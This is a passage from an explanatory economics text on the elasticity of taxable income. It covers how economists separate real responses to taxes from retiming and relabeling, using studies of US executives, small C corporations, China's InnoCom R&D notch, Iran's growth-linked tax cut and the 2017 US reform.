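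Chetty roughly estimated how much sheltering wastes. A business that deals in cash to hide sales gives up the convenience of cards, which is worth perhaps 2 to 4 percent of each transaction, judging by the fees that firms pay to card companies. An offshore account with $1 million in it costs about 0.2 percent of the balance to set up and keep, and a trust of that size costs about 2 percent. Feldstein's formula assumes that the last sheltered dollar wastes an amount equal to the tax rate, which was about 40 percent for the highest American earners. If that dollar actually wastes 4 cents, μ is only 0.1.

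These are average costs from a survey of only seven banks and six law firms, but the argument depends on the cost of the last dollar, which may be much higher. Chetty also leaves out extra risk and some legal fees. For some kinds of avoidance, Feldstein's assumption is about right. People who buy a bigger house or fly first class just to lower their taxes keep spending this way until the last dollar is worth 40 cents less to them than a dollar of ordinary spending, and nobody else receives the 40 cents.

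If sheltering is so cheap, it's also odd that people don't do much more of it. Fines and other transfers are one explanation. The published version of Chetty's paper adds another, that some people overestimate what sheltering would cost them. In that case too, the tax rate overstates the social cost of the last sheltered dollar.

Better evidence could come from comparing reported income with consumption, because people who waste resources must consume less. Chetty cites a study of Russia's 2001 tax reform by Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues. Reported taxable income changed a lot, but the level and makeup of people's consumption hardly did. That suggests the waste was small there, leaving aside any guilt people felt, which consumption data wouldn't show.

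Chetty applies the same reasoning to company profits. If reported profits respond to the corporate tax mainly because firms change how they report them, and doing so costs little, estimates based on the ETI overstate the efficiency loss from the tax. The ETI would still be needed to predict revenue, because the tax base shrinks by the same amount whether a firm hides a dollar of profit or never earns it.

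Some responses to a higher tax rate benefit other people. If someone gives more to charity, the deduction lowers their taxable income, but the recipients gain. Saez and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people respond only by giving more, and each extra dollar is worth as much to others as the tax the government forgoes. The ETI could then be large even though the deadweight loss is zero.

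### Income that turns up on another return

The derivation above also assumes that a dollar missing from one tax return is missing from all of them, which was often untrue after the 1986 reform. For example, when a bakery with $200,000 of profit becomes an S corporation, the profit moves from the corporate return to the owner's personal return. To a researcher with only personal returns, as Feldstein had, the owner appears to have responded to the tax cut by earning another $200,000.

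According to Saez and colleagues, Slemrod's work and a 2000 study he wrote with Roger Gordon have firmly established that part of the surge in top personal incomes came from the corporate sector in this way. To correct for such shifts, they subtract the tax collected on the income in its new base. If a fraction s of the income that leaves one tax base reappears in another taxed at rate t, the government loses τ − st on each departing dollar instead of τ. In their example of the top 1 percent, if half of the departing income moves to a base taxed at 30 percent, the deadweight loss per extra dollar falls from 76 cents to 32 cents, although the elasticity is still 0.5. They consider this assumption realistic for the 1986 shift between corporate and personal income.

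The correction can also increase the estimated damage. Most American states that tax income define it in nearly the same way as the federal government. If a higher federal rate reduces reported income, the states lose revenue too, and an analysis of the federal tax alone understates the damage. Income that people move from one year to the next needs the same correction, because each year's return counts as a separate tax base.

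Kopczuk still regards shifting between tax bases as the biggest weakness of empirical work on the ETI. In 1998, Slemrod proposed that economists study the response of corporate and personal taxable income combined, including income in future years. Kopczuk would go further and study revenue, because corporate income and wages are taxed differently and adding them up makes little sense. But tax authorities rarely link firms' returns to those of their owners, and the owners of large companies are hard to trace.

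### An elasticity that lawmakers can change

How easily the three firms in the table can relabel depends partly on the government's choices. A government can merge two categories of expense so that a firm gains nothing by moving a dinner from one to the other, or it can hire more inspectors. Slemrod and Kopczuk concluded in *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2002) that the ETI depends on how lawmakers define the tax base and how strictly officials enforce it, as well as on what taxpayers want.

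Closing the loophole would let the government raise revenue again without cutting the tax rate, because the firm in the bottom row has the same true profit and the same real response as the firm in the top row, where the ETI is 1. Someone who treats the bottom row's ETI of 3 as fixed will recommend a lower rate instead. Kopczuk explains that if the tax base is fixed, the best reform may be a less progressive tax, while a government that can also broaden the base might do better with a more progressive one.

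Slovakia's minimum tax changed how much firms could gain by reporting low profits. It required companies to pay a fixed amount even if they reported no taxable income, though they could set some of the payment against tax in later years. Using the tax returns of all Slovak corporations from 2010 to 2020, Bukovina, Lichard and colleagues (2025) found in *Corporate Minimum Tax and the Elasticity of Taxable Income* that many firms that had been reporting zero immediately began to report just enough income for the tax on it to equal the minimum.

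Bukovina and colleagues estimate ETIs between 0.33 and 2.28 for firms in different categories of turnover and value-added tax registration. They conclude that the minimum tax raised revenue while reducing the overall deadweight loss, and it seems to have had only limited effects on whether firms operated at all. The ETI estimates alone don't show whether firms changed their true profit or only how they reported it. But the fast move from zero to the new minimum suggests that the zeros had been partly a matter of bookkeeping, since few businesses can change their true profit so precisely and so soon.

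### How responsive are corporate profits?

Feldstein and most of his successors studied individuals, but economists have extended the reasoning to firms. *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Optimal Corporate Taxes*, by Swonder and Vergara, presents a model in which the elasticity of taxable profits is enough to calculate the efficiency cost of a corporate tax. To choose the best rate, a government also has to know whether the tax lowers wages and decide how much weight to give firms' owners compared with their workers.

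Until recently, estimates of this elasticity were hard to compare because researchers in each country used their own methods. Some were as high as 5. *The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries* (Agostini, Asatryan and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to confidential tax returns from sixteen countries. Its estimates range from 0.08 to 1.9, with an average of 0.79.

The method relies on a kink in the tax schedule at zero taxable income, which all of these countries share. A firm that reports a loss owes no tax on an extra dollar of income, but a firm with positive taxable income pays the full corporate rate on it. The more firms bunch at zero, the larger the estimated elasticity. Using the same kink makes the estimates comparable across countries, but they come from firms with taxable income near zero, and very profitable firms might respond quite differently.

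*Corporate tax responsiveness varies across countries* (Patel, Bilicka and Seegert, 2026), by three members of the team, reports that about half of the variation in responsiveness between countries is associated with features of their tax systems, including the tax rate, the treatment of losses and the rules for groups of companies. Taxable income tends to be more responsive where firms can use their losses more flexibly or have more scope to shift income, and less responsive where the rules are tighter or the tax rate is higher. The rest of the variation is related to the mix of firms and to features of the economy such as the importance of manufacturing and foreign investment.

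This is roughly what one would expect if the ETI depends partly on policy choices. The evidence is weaker than a reform would provide, because the sample has only sixteen countries, which differ in many ways. Countries with flexible loss rules may also have firms that would be responsive under any rules.

The differences matter a lot for tax policy. Patel and colleagues estimate that the economic cost of raising another dollar from the corporate tax is a few cents in some countries and almost 80 cents in others. If every country had a tax rate of 25 percent, the formula above would imply a wider range, from about 3 cents at the lowest elasticity to $1.73 at the highest. The estimated range is narrower, perhaps partly because countries with higher elasticities tend to have lower tax rates.

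For the United States, Patel and colleagues cite a recent estimate of about 0.89. To illustrate an elasticity of about this size, they use an economy with $10 trillion of corporate taxable income and a 21 percent tax rate. A tax cut that lets firms keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar would cost the government $79 billion if firms didn't react. With an elasticity of 1, firms report another $100 billion of income, and the government gets $21 billion back.

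That $100 billion might come from new factories, from profits that firms had been booking abroad, or from deductions that they no longer claim. Patel and colleagues state that the elasticity doesn't distinguish changes in economic activity from changes in reporting. Their estimates also don't separate firms that switch between paying the corporate tax and having their profits taxed on their owners' personal returns.

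The average elasticity of 0.79 is therefore consistent with very different behavior by firms. Suppose true profits have an elasticity of only 0.30 and relabeling, though still small compared with total profits, makes up the rest. At a tax rate of 25 percent, the deadweight loss per extra dollar of revenue is 36 cents if the cost of relabeling is all waste, about 14 cents if it is all transfers to other private parties, and 11 cents if it all goes to the government in fines.

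## How can a timing shift be told from a lasting change?

In yearly figures, a timing shift appears as a spike and a dip in income that nearly cancel out. When people expect a tax rate to rise, they report unusually high income just before the increase and unusually low income just after it. When they expect a cut, the dip comes first. In a lasting response to a tax increase, income falls and stays down.

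### Two firms and two windows

Suppose a government announces during year 2 that the tax on profits will rise from 20 to 30 percent at the start of year 3, which will lower the net-of-tax rate by 12.5 percent. One hypothetical firm moves $30,000 of income from year 3 into year 2, and its only lasting response is to earn $5,000 less a year. A second firm doesn't move any income between years, but it permanently cuts back its business.

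| Firm | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Elasticity from years 2 and 3 | Elasticity from years 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts income | $200,000 | $230,000 | $165,000 | $195,000 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Cuts back for good | $200,000 | $200,000 | $143,000 | $143,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

An economist who compares only the years just before and after the increase gets the same large elasticity for both firms. Comparing year 1 with year 4 distinguishes the firms because it leaves out the years next to the change. Comparing the average of years 1 and 2 with the average of years 3 and 4 works less well. The first firm's elasticity is still 1.3, because the $30,000 raises the "before" average and lowers the "after" average.

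A longer window gives other causes more time to affect incomes. The United States raised its top income tax rate from 31 to 39.6 percent in 1993, and Saez and colleagues compared the incomes of the top 1 percent with those of the next 9 percent, whose rates hardly changed. They get an elasticity of about 1 using 1992 and 1993, but a negative one using 1991 and 1994, which would mean that the rich responded to the tax increase by earning more. Top incomes were probably growing faster for other reasons, a problem that also affected Feldstein's comparison.

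Correcting for that growth can again make a timing shift look like a lasting change. For 1991 to 1997, the same comparison gives an elasticity of −0.4. When Saez and colleagues allow each group its own growth trend, the estimate rises to 1.3, because the calculation then treats the sudden drop from 1992 to 1993 as permanent. Yearly totals alone can't show whether a change was lasting, so it helps to know which income moved.

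### The rush to sell in 1986

In the classic example of a timing shift, people realized nearly twice as much in capital gains in 1986 as in 1985, just before the top rate on gains rose from 20 to 28 percent. A shareholder with a $100,000 gain could save $8,000 by selling in December instead of January, and could buy the same shares back at once.

People who planned to hold their shares for many years had less reason to hurry, since selling meant paying the tax long before they had to. If money earns 7 percent a year, $28,000 of tax due in five years costs about as much as $20,000 today. So selling early saved money only for people who would otherwise have sold within about five years. The drop in sales after 1986 could therefore be spread over several years, making it shallower than the spike and harder to see.

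Early studies compared different taxpayers in a single year and couldn't separate a temporary response from a permanent one. Slemrod reports that later studies, which followed the same people over time, found the temporary response to be much larger than the permanent one.

### Executives and their stock options

People could also see the 1993 tax increase coming, because Bill Clinton had won the 1992 election promising to raise taxes on high incomes. In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000), the economist Austan Goolsbee examined how several thousand corporate executives responded. American companies must publish each component of their top five executives' pay, so he could see which kinds of pay changed.

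The executives' average taxable pay rose by 27 percent, or $242,000, from 1991 to 1992, according to a summary by Goolsbee's business school, Chicago Booth. It then fell by almost 16 percent, or $179,000, in 1993, but stayed above its 1991 level. Goolsbee estimates that the elasticity is more than 1 in the short run, but at most 0.4 and probably close to zero after one year.

Nearly all of the response came from stock options, which let an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price. The profit from most options counts as ordinary income in the year the executive uses them, and the executive can usually choose that year. Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, cashed in almost $200 million of options on November 30, 1992, and none in 1993. His decision explains more than 2 percent of the 1993 fall in taxable income among the million highest-income taxpayers. Executives without options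 were about a sixth as responsive.

In a follow-up paper, *Taxes, High-Income Executives, and the Perils of Revenue Estimation* (2000), Goolsbee made the test more formal by relating each executive's taxable pay to the net-of-tax rate (the share of an extra dollar kept after tax) in the current year and the following year. Executives reported about 1.04 percent less pay when the current year's rate was 1 percent lower, and about 0.96 percent more when the following year's rate was 1 percent lower. Once a tax increase is fully in place, both rates are lower and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a lasting elasticity of about 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

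The main rival explanation is that share prices rose in the early 1990s, since executives exercise more options after prices rise. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman found that the evidence of retiming disappeared once they allowed for past share returns, but their sample covered only the chief executives of very large companies. Goolsbee also allowed for returns and still found retiming in his larger sample. The evidence that executives moved income is therefore good, though the size of the shift depends on which executives are studied.

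Income can return quickly to its old level even when a tax has lasting effects, because two lasting changes can offset each other. *How Executive Compensation Changes In Response To Personal Income Tax Shocks*, a study of American state taxes from 1992 to 2022, finds that chief executives' pay rises by 6.4 to 7.4 percent within two years of a large tax increase. Employers seem to bear most of the tax. Such a raise could hide a fall in income from other causes. These raises probably matter less under a federal tax, which an executive can't escape by taking a job in another state.

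### Firms that made their losses bigger

The executives Goolsbee studied retimed income to lower their own taxes, and companies do the same. The 1986 reform cut the top corporate rate from 46 percent in 1986 to 40 percent in 1987 and 34 percent in 1988. A firm that made a loss could set it against profits from earlier years and reclaim the tax it had paid on them. A dollar of loss could bring a refund of 46 cents if set against a year taxed at the old rate, but would save only 34 cents if kept to offset a future profit. Loss-making firms therefore had a reason to enlarge their losses while the better refund was available, by bringing expenses forward and putting off income.

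Maydew (1997), in *Tax-induced earnings management by firms with net operating losses*, estimated that these firms shifted $27.2 billion of operating income, as reported by Shackelford and Shevlin (2000) in *Empirical Tax Research in Accounting*. The firms would have shifted another $2.6 billion if a bigger loss hadn't also made them look more heavily indebted, which can put a firm in breach of its loan agreements. That $2.6 billion is less than a tenth of what they would otherwise have shifted, though Shackelford and Shevlin call the restraint substantial.

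The 1986 law also gave companies subject to its minimum tax a reason to report more profit in 1986, because from 1987 to 1989 that tax depended partly on the profit they reported to shareholders. Shackelford and Shevlin knew of no study that had examined this incentive together with the incentive to delay profit. If some firms delay profit while others report it early, total profit can look smooth even though firms have shifted a great deal of it.

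Firms also enlarge their losses when no rate change is coming, because a refund gives them cash now. Chicago Booth Review's *How Companies Will Game Tax Cuts* (2013) reports an estimate by Merle Erickson, Shane Heitzman and Frank Zhang that American companies brought forward about $64.7 billion of losses between 1981 and 2010 to claim refunds. Companies short of cash did this more aggressively.

### Retimed records and retimed acts

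The companies in that study used quite different methods. A firm that writes down old inventory changes the date of an entry in its books, but the goods stay on the shelf. A firm that sells a building at a loss makes a real change, because another company now owns the building. Yearly tax figures can look the same in both cases.

It can be hard to tell whether people changed when something happened or only the date they reported for it. Slemrod describes a study of deaths around changes in the US estate tax, which found that people were slightly more likely to die when the tax was lower. Some may have held on for a few more days, but he points out that part of the effect may come from families misreporting the date of death.

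The evidence is better for business investment. In *Tax Policy and Abnormal Investment Behavior*, Xu and Zwick (2024) studied more than 16,000 listed American firms from 1984 to 2016. On average, a firm's capital spending in the last quarter of its financial year was 36 percent above the average of the other three quarters.

US tax rules reward firms for buying equipment just before the year ends. A firm deducts the cost of equipment over several years, and the rules usually treat all equipment bought during a year as if it were bought at midyear. A firm that buys a $100 computer on the last day of the year can therefore deduct $20 for that year. If it waits until the next day, it must take that deduction and all the following ones a year later. At a tax rate of 35 percent and a discount rate of 7 percent, buying one day earlier is worth $2.04.

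Several findings connect the spikes to the tax year:

- When 81 firms moved the end of their financial year by six months, the spikes moved with it.
- The median firm with taxable income had a spike of about 20 percent, while the median firm without any had almost none.
- Spikes were much smaller in Australia, New Zealand and France, where a machine bought in the last month earns only one month's deduction.

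Taxes explain only part of the spikes. Some managers also rush to spend a budget before it expires, and firms with more complicated structures have larger spikes. Xu and Zwick compare the same firm in different years and find that having taxable income raises the spike by 7.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the average spike in that sample.

Xu and Zwick also have independent evidence that the firms were not just backdating their invoices. Census surveys, which the buyers can't easily influence, show that American manufacturers ship more capital goods in the months when financial years commonly end, and suppliers build up stock in advance.

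### Does total investment rise too?

If a firm only moves a purchase from January to December, its investment should be unusually low soon afterward. Xu and Zwick looked for this dip by following firms for three years after a large spike in investment. A firm that buys a lot of equipment in December may be doing well and expanding anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Instead, they compared firms that had taxable income in the year of the spike with firms that didn't, using only firms within $10 million of zero taxable income. Both groups had bought heavily at the end of the year, but only the first could use the deduction immediately.

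Investment did not dip after the spike in either group. Among firms without taxable income, yearly investment over the next three years was higher than before the spike by about 11, 13 and 17 percent of the firm's original capital. Among taxable firms, the increase was 4, 6 and 5 percentage points larger. Xu and Zwick conclude that the tax incentive raised investment over those years as well as moving it within the year, which would make part of the spike a real response.

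This is good evidence against a shift of a few weeks or months, but weaker evidence that firms buy more in the long run. A machine lasts for years, so a firm may bring forward a purchase it would otherwise have made much later. Xu and Zwick accept that the resulting fall in later purchases may be spread over a long period, and three years of data could easily miss it. Taxable firms are also more profitable, which gives them another reason to expand, but the result holds when Xu and Zwick control for cash flow and market value.

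### What retiming shows about a firm's goals

Moving income ahead of a tax increase and timing purchases for year-end both show that someone at the firm was paying attention to tax. A firm that moves income must have foreseen the increase, known the rule, and had someone who could choose the date. Year-end purchases instead require the firm to know whether it will have taxable income that year, which is easier to judge in December than in March.

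A timing shift shows only a little about what the firm wants. The first invented firm saves a one-time $3,000 by moving $30,000 from a year taxed at 30 percent to a year taxed at 20 percent. Any owner who wants more money would do the same if the accountant charged less than $3,000. The four years of figures don't show whether the owner would also close a workshop or turn away customers to lower the tax bill.

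As with relabeling, the firms that retime most may not be the ones that care most about tax. The 1986 reform reduced the reward for buying at the end of the year. Xu and Zwick estimate that year-end spikes in buying then shrank by 8.5 percentage points among the smallest quarter of firms but by only 0.7 points among the largest. They attribute the difference to small firms' greater need for cash. Executives without stock options may have disliked the 1993 tax increase as much as Eisner did, but they had no easy way to move their salaries into 1992.

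Maydew's indebted firms come closer to revealing a priority, because they passed up some of the refund available from retiming to avoid looking weaker to their lenders. To find out whether a firm would accept a lasting loss in return for lower taxes, an observer would have to watch it choose between, for example, a lower tax bill and a better location.

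## How much of firms' response to taxes is relabeling?

In the few cases economists have measured, much but not all of firms' response to taxes is a change in bookkeeping. Among small American companies, relabeling and timing shifts account for about two thirds of the fall in taxable income at a tax threshold. Among large Chinese companies that responded to a tax break for research, about a quarter of the reported research spending was for something else. Both figures depend on assumptions. To tell bookkeeping changes from real ones, researchers compare a firm's tax return with something the firm had less reason to adjust or couldn't adjust alone, such as its sales, a related category of expenses, its return for another tax, or its employees' wage records.

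### Profit margins at a tax threshold

The American estimate comes from *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?*, which uses the tax returns of C corporations from 2004 to 2014. These companies owed 15 percent on their first dollar of taxable income and nothing if they had none. Many reported taxable income of almost exactly zero, but some of them would have reported that even without the tax.

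To find out how many, the researchers used unused losses from earlier years, which a company can subtract from this year's profit. A company with $10,250 of old losses starts to owe tax when its profit passes $10,250, while one with $11,250 doesn't owe tax until its profit passes $11,250. If unusually many companies in the first group report a profit of about $10,250, and companies in the second group don't, the tax is the likely reason, because the two groups have similar income, costs and assets, and a company can't change how much it lost in earlier years.

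The researchers made this comparison at 201 points between $5,000 and $15,000 and found that companies cut their taxable income by 8.9 percent at the threshold. To turn this into an elasticity, they also needed the size of the tax increase. A company below the threshold pays no tax today on another dollar of income, but that dollar uses up a dollar of old losses that might have saved tax later. The researchers value this future tax at roughly 6 cents. Including it reduces the fall in the net-of-tax rate at the threshold from 16.3 percent to 9.8 percent, which raises the ETI from 0.55 to 0.91.

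They then used profit margins, meaning taxable income as a share of sales, to separate real changes from relabeling. They assumed that a firm that really shrinks cuts its sales and costs in the same proportion, so its margin stays the same. A firm that only adjusts its books reports less taxable income without a matching drop in sales, so its margin falls. The furniture maker example shows how this method works and how it can go wrong.

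| What the firm does | Sales | Costs | Taxable income | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | 20% |
| Cuts sales and all costs by 10% | $900,000 | $720,000 | $180,000 | 20% |
| Claims $20,000 of extra deductions | $1,000,000 | $820,000 | $180,000 | 18% |
| Cuts sales by 10% but still pays $200,000 in rent | $900,000 | $740,000 | $160,000 | 17.8% |

Taxable income falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, but the margin distinguishes the two responses. In the last row, the firm cuts production but still pays full rent. Its response is entirely real, yet the method would attribute more than half of it to relabeling. The method could also understate relabeling, because a firm's margin rises if it drops its least profitable products first.

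In the actual data, margins were about 6 percent lower among companies at or above the threshold than among those below it, after controls for current income and old losses. This gives an elasticity of 0.61 for changes in the books. The researchers didn't measure changes in hiring or equipment, so they got the real elasticity of 0.30 by subtracting 0.61 from the total of 0.91. Any error in the 0.61 carries over to the 0.30. For example, if noise in the data hides some of the fall in margins, the real elasticity comes out too large.

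The researchers tested their assumption on about five million yearly observations of companies that stayed below the threshold two years in a row and so had little reason to adjust their books. When sales changed by 1 percent, costs changed by 1.007 percent on average. Margins also showed no drop at arbitrary income levels where the tax rate doesn't change. This is good evidence that margins don't usually depend on size, at least for small changes. It is weaker evidence about companies that deliberately cut back because of a tax, since a planned cut may affect different costs than an ordinary bad year does.

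The results for the two accounting methods are another reason for caution. If cash firms respond more strongly because their income is easier to retime, the extra response should be mostly bookkeeping. Cash firms cut taxable income by about 2.4 percentage points more than accrual firms, but the estimation method classifies about 1.5 of those points as real. Cash firms may be able to adjust their business more easily, or the estimation method may misclassify some of their bookkeeping as real change. The real response of accrual firms is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so part of the gap may be noise.

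The median company in the sample took in only about $226,000 a year. A company that small can easily pay a bill a week early, but it can't easily reorganize its business around a threshold it may never meet again. The researchers therefore warn that 0.30 may be a lower bound for the real response to a lasting tax change, in which case bookkeeping's share would be less than two-thirds in the long run.

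### A drop in the neighboring expenses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, could observe relabeling more directly, because their data include the expenses that firms seem to have relabeled. They studied InnoCom, a program that taxed the profits of approved high-tech firms at 15 percent instead of the usual 25. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D). From 2008 the minimum was 6 percent for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 3 percent for firms with sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million), and 4 percent for those in between.

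The lower rate applied to the whole profit, so each minimum was a notch. A firm with sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and R&D of 2.9 percent of sales would save about 3 million in tax by reporting another 300,000 yuan of research.

In tax records for 2008 to 2011, manufacturing firms bunched at the R&D minimum for their own size, but not at the minimums for the other two sizes. Large foreign-owned firms had separate low tax rates until 2008 and began to bunch only after losing them. Chen and colleagues compared the distribution of R&D with a smooth curve fitted to firms further from the minimum. They estimate that in 2011 the program raised reported R&D by 25 percent among large firms in the affected range, 17 percent among medium firms and 10 percent among small ones.

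Chinese accounting counts R&D as part of administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and office equipment, and they used this to test whether the extra research was real. If a firm records a sales trip as research, its reported R&D rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount, whereas a firm that hires another chemist has no obvious reason to travel less.

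Other administrative expenses fall suddenly at each minimum, and only for the size group that the minimum applies to. The drop is 0.8 percent of sales for large firms (about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify), 1.3 percent for medium firms and 1.4 percent for small firms.

Firms could also produce this pattern without misreporting. A firm may have been doing more research than it recorded and started to count it properly once the tax break rewarded it, or it may have cut its office staff to pay for a laboratory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and also that firms above the minimum differ from those below because they chose to apply. When they assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, the estimated cost of relabeling rose slightly and their other estimates hardly changed. That is reassuring, but the true share could be higher than a quarter.

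They also checked whether firms manipulated their sales figures. Because the rule sets a minimum for R&D as a share of sales, a firm could meet it by hiding sales or pushing some into the next year. If many firms did this, average sales would dip at the minimum, but they don't. A firm could also exaggerate its sales to reach a larger size class with a lower minimum, but firms don't bunch just above the cutoffs of 50 and 200 million yuan. Chen and colleagues give two likely reasons why firms don't seem to manipulate sales. The tax authority keeps invoices from each firm's trading partners for value-added tax (VAT), so a false sales figure might not match them. Managers also dislike reporting low sales because others judge their performance by sales.

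The invoices also make it hard to invent an expense, but they are much less useful against relabeling. A receipt for a train ticket is evidence that somebody took a train, but it doesn't show whether the passenger was going to a laboratory or a sales meeting.

To estimate how much R&D was relabeled, Chen and colleagues built a model in which a firm can do more research, which makes it more productive later, or relabel other expenses as R&D and risk a penalty. They simulated 30,000 firms and chose the costs and benefits that best reproduced the behavior of large firms, including the drop in other expenses. In the fitted model, an average of 24.2 percent of the R&D reported by firms that responded to the program was relabeled. The share was 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile of firms and 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. Firms for which extra research was expensive relabeled the most.

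The 24.2 percent isn't directly comparable with the American two thirds, because it is a share of all the research these firms reported, including what they would have done anyway. In the model, the median responding firm also increased its real research by 16.4 percent. Suppose such a firm reports R&D of exactly 3 percent of sales and has relabeled 24.2 percent of it. Its real research is then about 2.27 percent of sales, compared with 1.95 percent without the program. Its reported research has risen by 1.05 percentage points, and relabeling accounts for 0.73 points of that, or about 70 percent. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that relabeling's share of the response may have been similar in the two countries.

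Relabeling can also make research look less useful than it is. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's real R&D raises its productivity by 9 percent. An economist who used the reported figures would get a lower estimate, because they would be dividing the gains from research by a total that included relabeled expenses such as train tickets.

A notch may be better than an ordinary tax credit if firms can relabel easily, although economists usually advise against notches because two nearly identical firms can end up with very different tax bills. A credit rewards every yuan of reported research at every firm, so tax inspectors have to spread their attention over all of them. InnoCom required firms to apply and undergo a special audit, which let inspectors concentrate on fewer firms and made relabeling riskier for each one. In the simulations, a credit increases real research more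 effectively when firms have little incentive to relabel, while a notch can cost the government less when relabeling is common.

The notch has to be well designed, though, because a larger tax cut attracts less productive firms with higher research costs, which have more reason to relabel. With the minimum set at 6 percent, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent increases the relabeled share by almost 10 percentage points.

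### Two returns from the same firm

Tax breaks can also lead firms to report too much income. *Rewarding Nominal Growth* (Dashtimanesh and Vesal 2025), an early draft, studies an Iranian policy that lowers a firm's tax rate when its taxable income grows. The normal corporate rate is 25 percent, and it falls by one percentage point for every 10 percent growth in taxable income over the previous year, up to five points. The rule doesn't adjust for inflation, which ranged from 9 to almost 46 percent a year over the period.

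Suppose a firm earned 100 million rials last year and 148 million this year. If it reports honestly, it pays 21 percent of 148 million, which is 31.1 million. If it reports 150 million, it pays 20 percent, which is 30 million. It saves 1.1 million rials by reporting 2 million that it never earned.

Dashtimanesh and Vesal used the tax returns of all Iranian companies from 2013 to 2022. Firms bunch clearly at 50 percent growth in the later years but not in 2014 and 2015. On average, a cut of one percentage point in the tax rate raised reported growth by 1.17 percentage points. The yearly estimates range from 0.17 in 2016 to 4.35 in 2021 but don't rise steadily. Those for 2016, 2017 and 2019 are too imprecise to rule out no response.

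The researchers then compared each firm's income tax return with the value added it reported for VAT. Different auditors usually handled the two taxes and couldn't see each other's records. Growth in value added drops as reported income growth passes 50 percent, whereas it should change smoothly if the growth in income were real. Some firms may aim for round numbers for reasons unrelated to the tax break, so the researchers also measured the drop among firms that hadn't applied for the break. The drop was 11.09 percentage points larger among applicants.

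Value added includes more than profit, such as wages, so profit can grow faster than value added without any misreporting when a firm's wage bill stays flat. But that wouldn't explain a sudden gap at exactly 50 percent. The comparison with other firms is less secure, because the policy may have made 50 percent a popular target even among firms that didn't apply.

Firms can also reach the target without inventing income. Iranian firms can declare some kinds of income exempt from tax, and applicants reduced the exempt share of their income in the year they first applied. Dashtimanesh and Vesal believe that firms also moved income between years, because firms became much less likely to report exactly the same taxable income as the year before when they first applied, and more likely to do so a year later. The initial drop is unsurprising, since a firm that reports growth can't report the same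 income as last year. Applicants' taxable income also stayed higher for at least four years, whereas a pure timing shift would have made it fall back.

Some of the growth may well have been real. Firms' workforces and value added also rose after they first applied, and neither had been on a different path beforehand. The policy may have encouraged firms to expand, or firms may apply when business is going well. The VAT comparison is therefore good evidence that some firms exaggerated their growth, but it doesn't show how much of the total growth was false.

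### Jobs, pay and equipment after a tax cut

Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings*, used wage records as a different kind of check when they studied the American tax reform of 2017. The reform cut the top tax rate on C corporations from 35 to 21 percent. Owners of S corporations received a smaller cut, from 39.6 to 37 percent, or to 29.6 percent if they qualified for a new deduction.

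Kennedy and colleagues compared C corporations with S corporations in the same industry and size group from 2013 to 2019, using a sample of 49,235 firms with at least ten employees each. Many C corporations had been making losses or paying less than the top rate, so on average their marginal tax rate fell by only 4.2 percentage points relative to S corporations. This raised their net-of-tax rate by 5.5 percent.

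The two groups had followed similar paths before the reform. Afterward, relative to S corporations, C corporations had:

- 4.6 percent more capital, such as buildings and equipment
- 2.7 percent higher sales
- 1.3 percent more employees
- a 2.0 percent larger payroll

About two thirds of the payroll growth came from extra workers and the rest from higher pay. Kennedy and colleagues found no relative gain for the median worker in a firm, but pay rose by 1.2 percent at the 95th percentile and by 2.6 percent, or about $9,700, for the five best-paid employees. Executives' raises were only modestly related to their firms' performance.

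The employment and pay figures come from the forms that employers file for each worker, but the capital and sales figures come from the firms' own tax returns and lack this outside check. Lester and Olbert point out more generally that researchers often measure real investment with accounting numbers, which may change when taxes do.

Kennedy and colleagues took several steps to keep shifting out of their results. The most obvious problem was timing, since C corporations had much the same reason as in 1986 to claim expenses before the tax cut and delay income until after it. Their taxable income dipped in 2017 and jumped in 2018, while investment and employment rose gradually. The main results hold up without those two years.

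They also excluded the 3 percent of firms that switched between C and S status, and firms with more than 5 percent of their sales abroad, which faced other changes in the same law. Adding multinational companies back didn't overturn the results. But the main sample also leaves out publicly traded companies, so the benchmark figures don't describe the American companies most able to move profit abroad.

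The study estimates an ETI of 0.70 without dividing it into real and reporting responses. Its other results allow a rough comparison with the small companies described earlier. Taxable income rose by 5.9 percent and sales by 2.7 percent, so if profit margins stay constant when a firm really grows, less than half of the rise in taxable income was real. That assumption is doubtful because a growing firm may spread the same rent over more sales and earn a higher margin without changing how it reports income. The taxable income figure also leaves out firms in years when they had no taxable income. The real share could easily be more than half.

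### Why the shares differ

Few studies look as closely as these at the boundary between real responses and reporting. Lester and Olbert found 272 papers on the real effects of taxes in eleven leading journals from 2000 to 2023, yet they still ask for more research that distinguishes real responses from reporting. They treat reporting responses as an established finding of accounting research, citing *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?* as their example. They also cite work by Kelley and colleagues showing substantial reclassification after the 2017 American tax reform. Lester and Olbert say other disciplines often overlook this response.

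Lester and Olbert also describe disagreements about real responses. Some studies find that firms invest much more when they can use a loss to reclaim taxes from earlier years, while others find little change in investment by loss-making firms. It is also often unclear whether a tax break causes new investment or pays for investment firms would have made anyway. There is no reliable typical share of relabeling to compare with the American and Chinese figures, and there are good reasons to expect the share to vary.

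How much firms relabel depends partly on the tax itself. The Texas reform favored one category of cost over another, which made relabeling worthwhile. InnoCom also favored one category, but its special audit made relabeling riskier, and real research had other benefits for the firm. The 2017 American tax cut applied to profit as a whole, so a firm would have gained little by moving an expense from one deductible category to another, although it could still choose when to claim the expense. The Iranian policy rewarded growth in taxable income, so firms could benefit by giving up exemptions they would normally want to keep.

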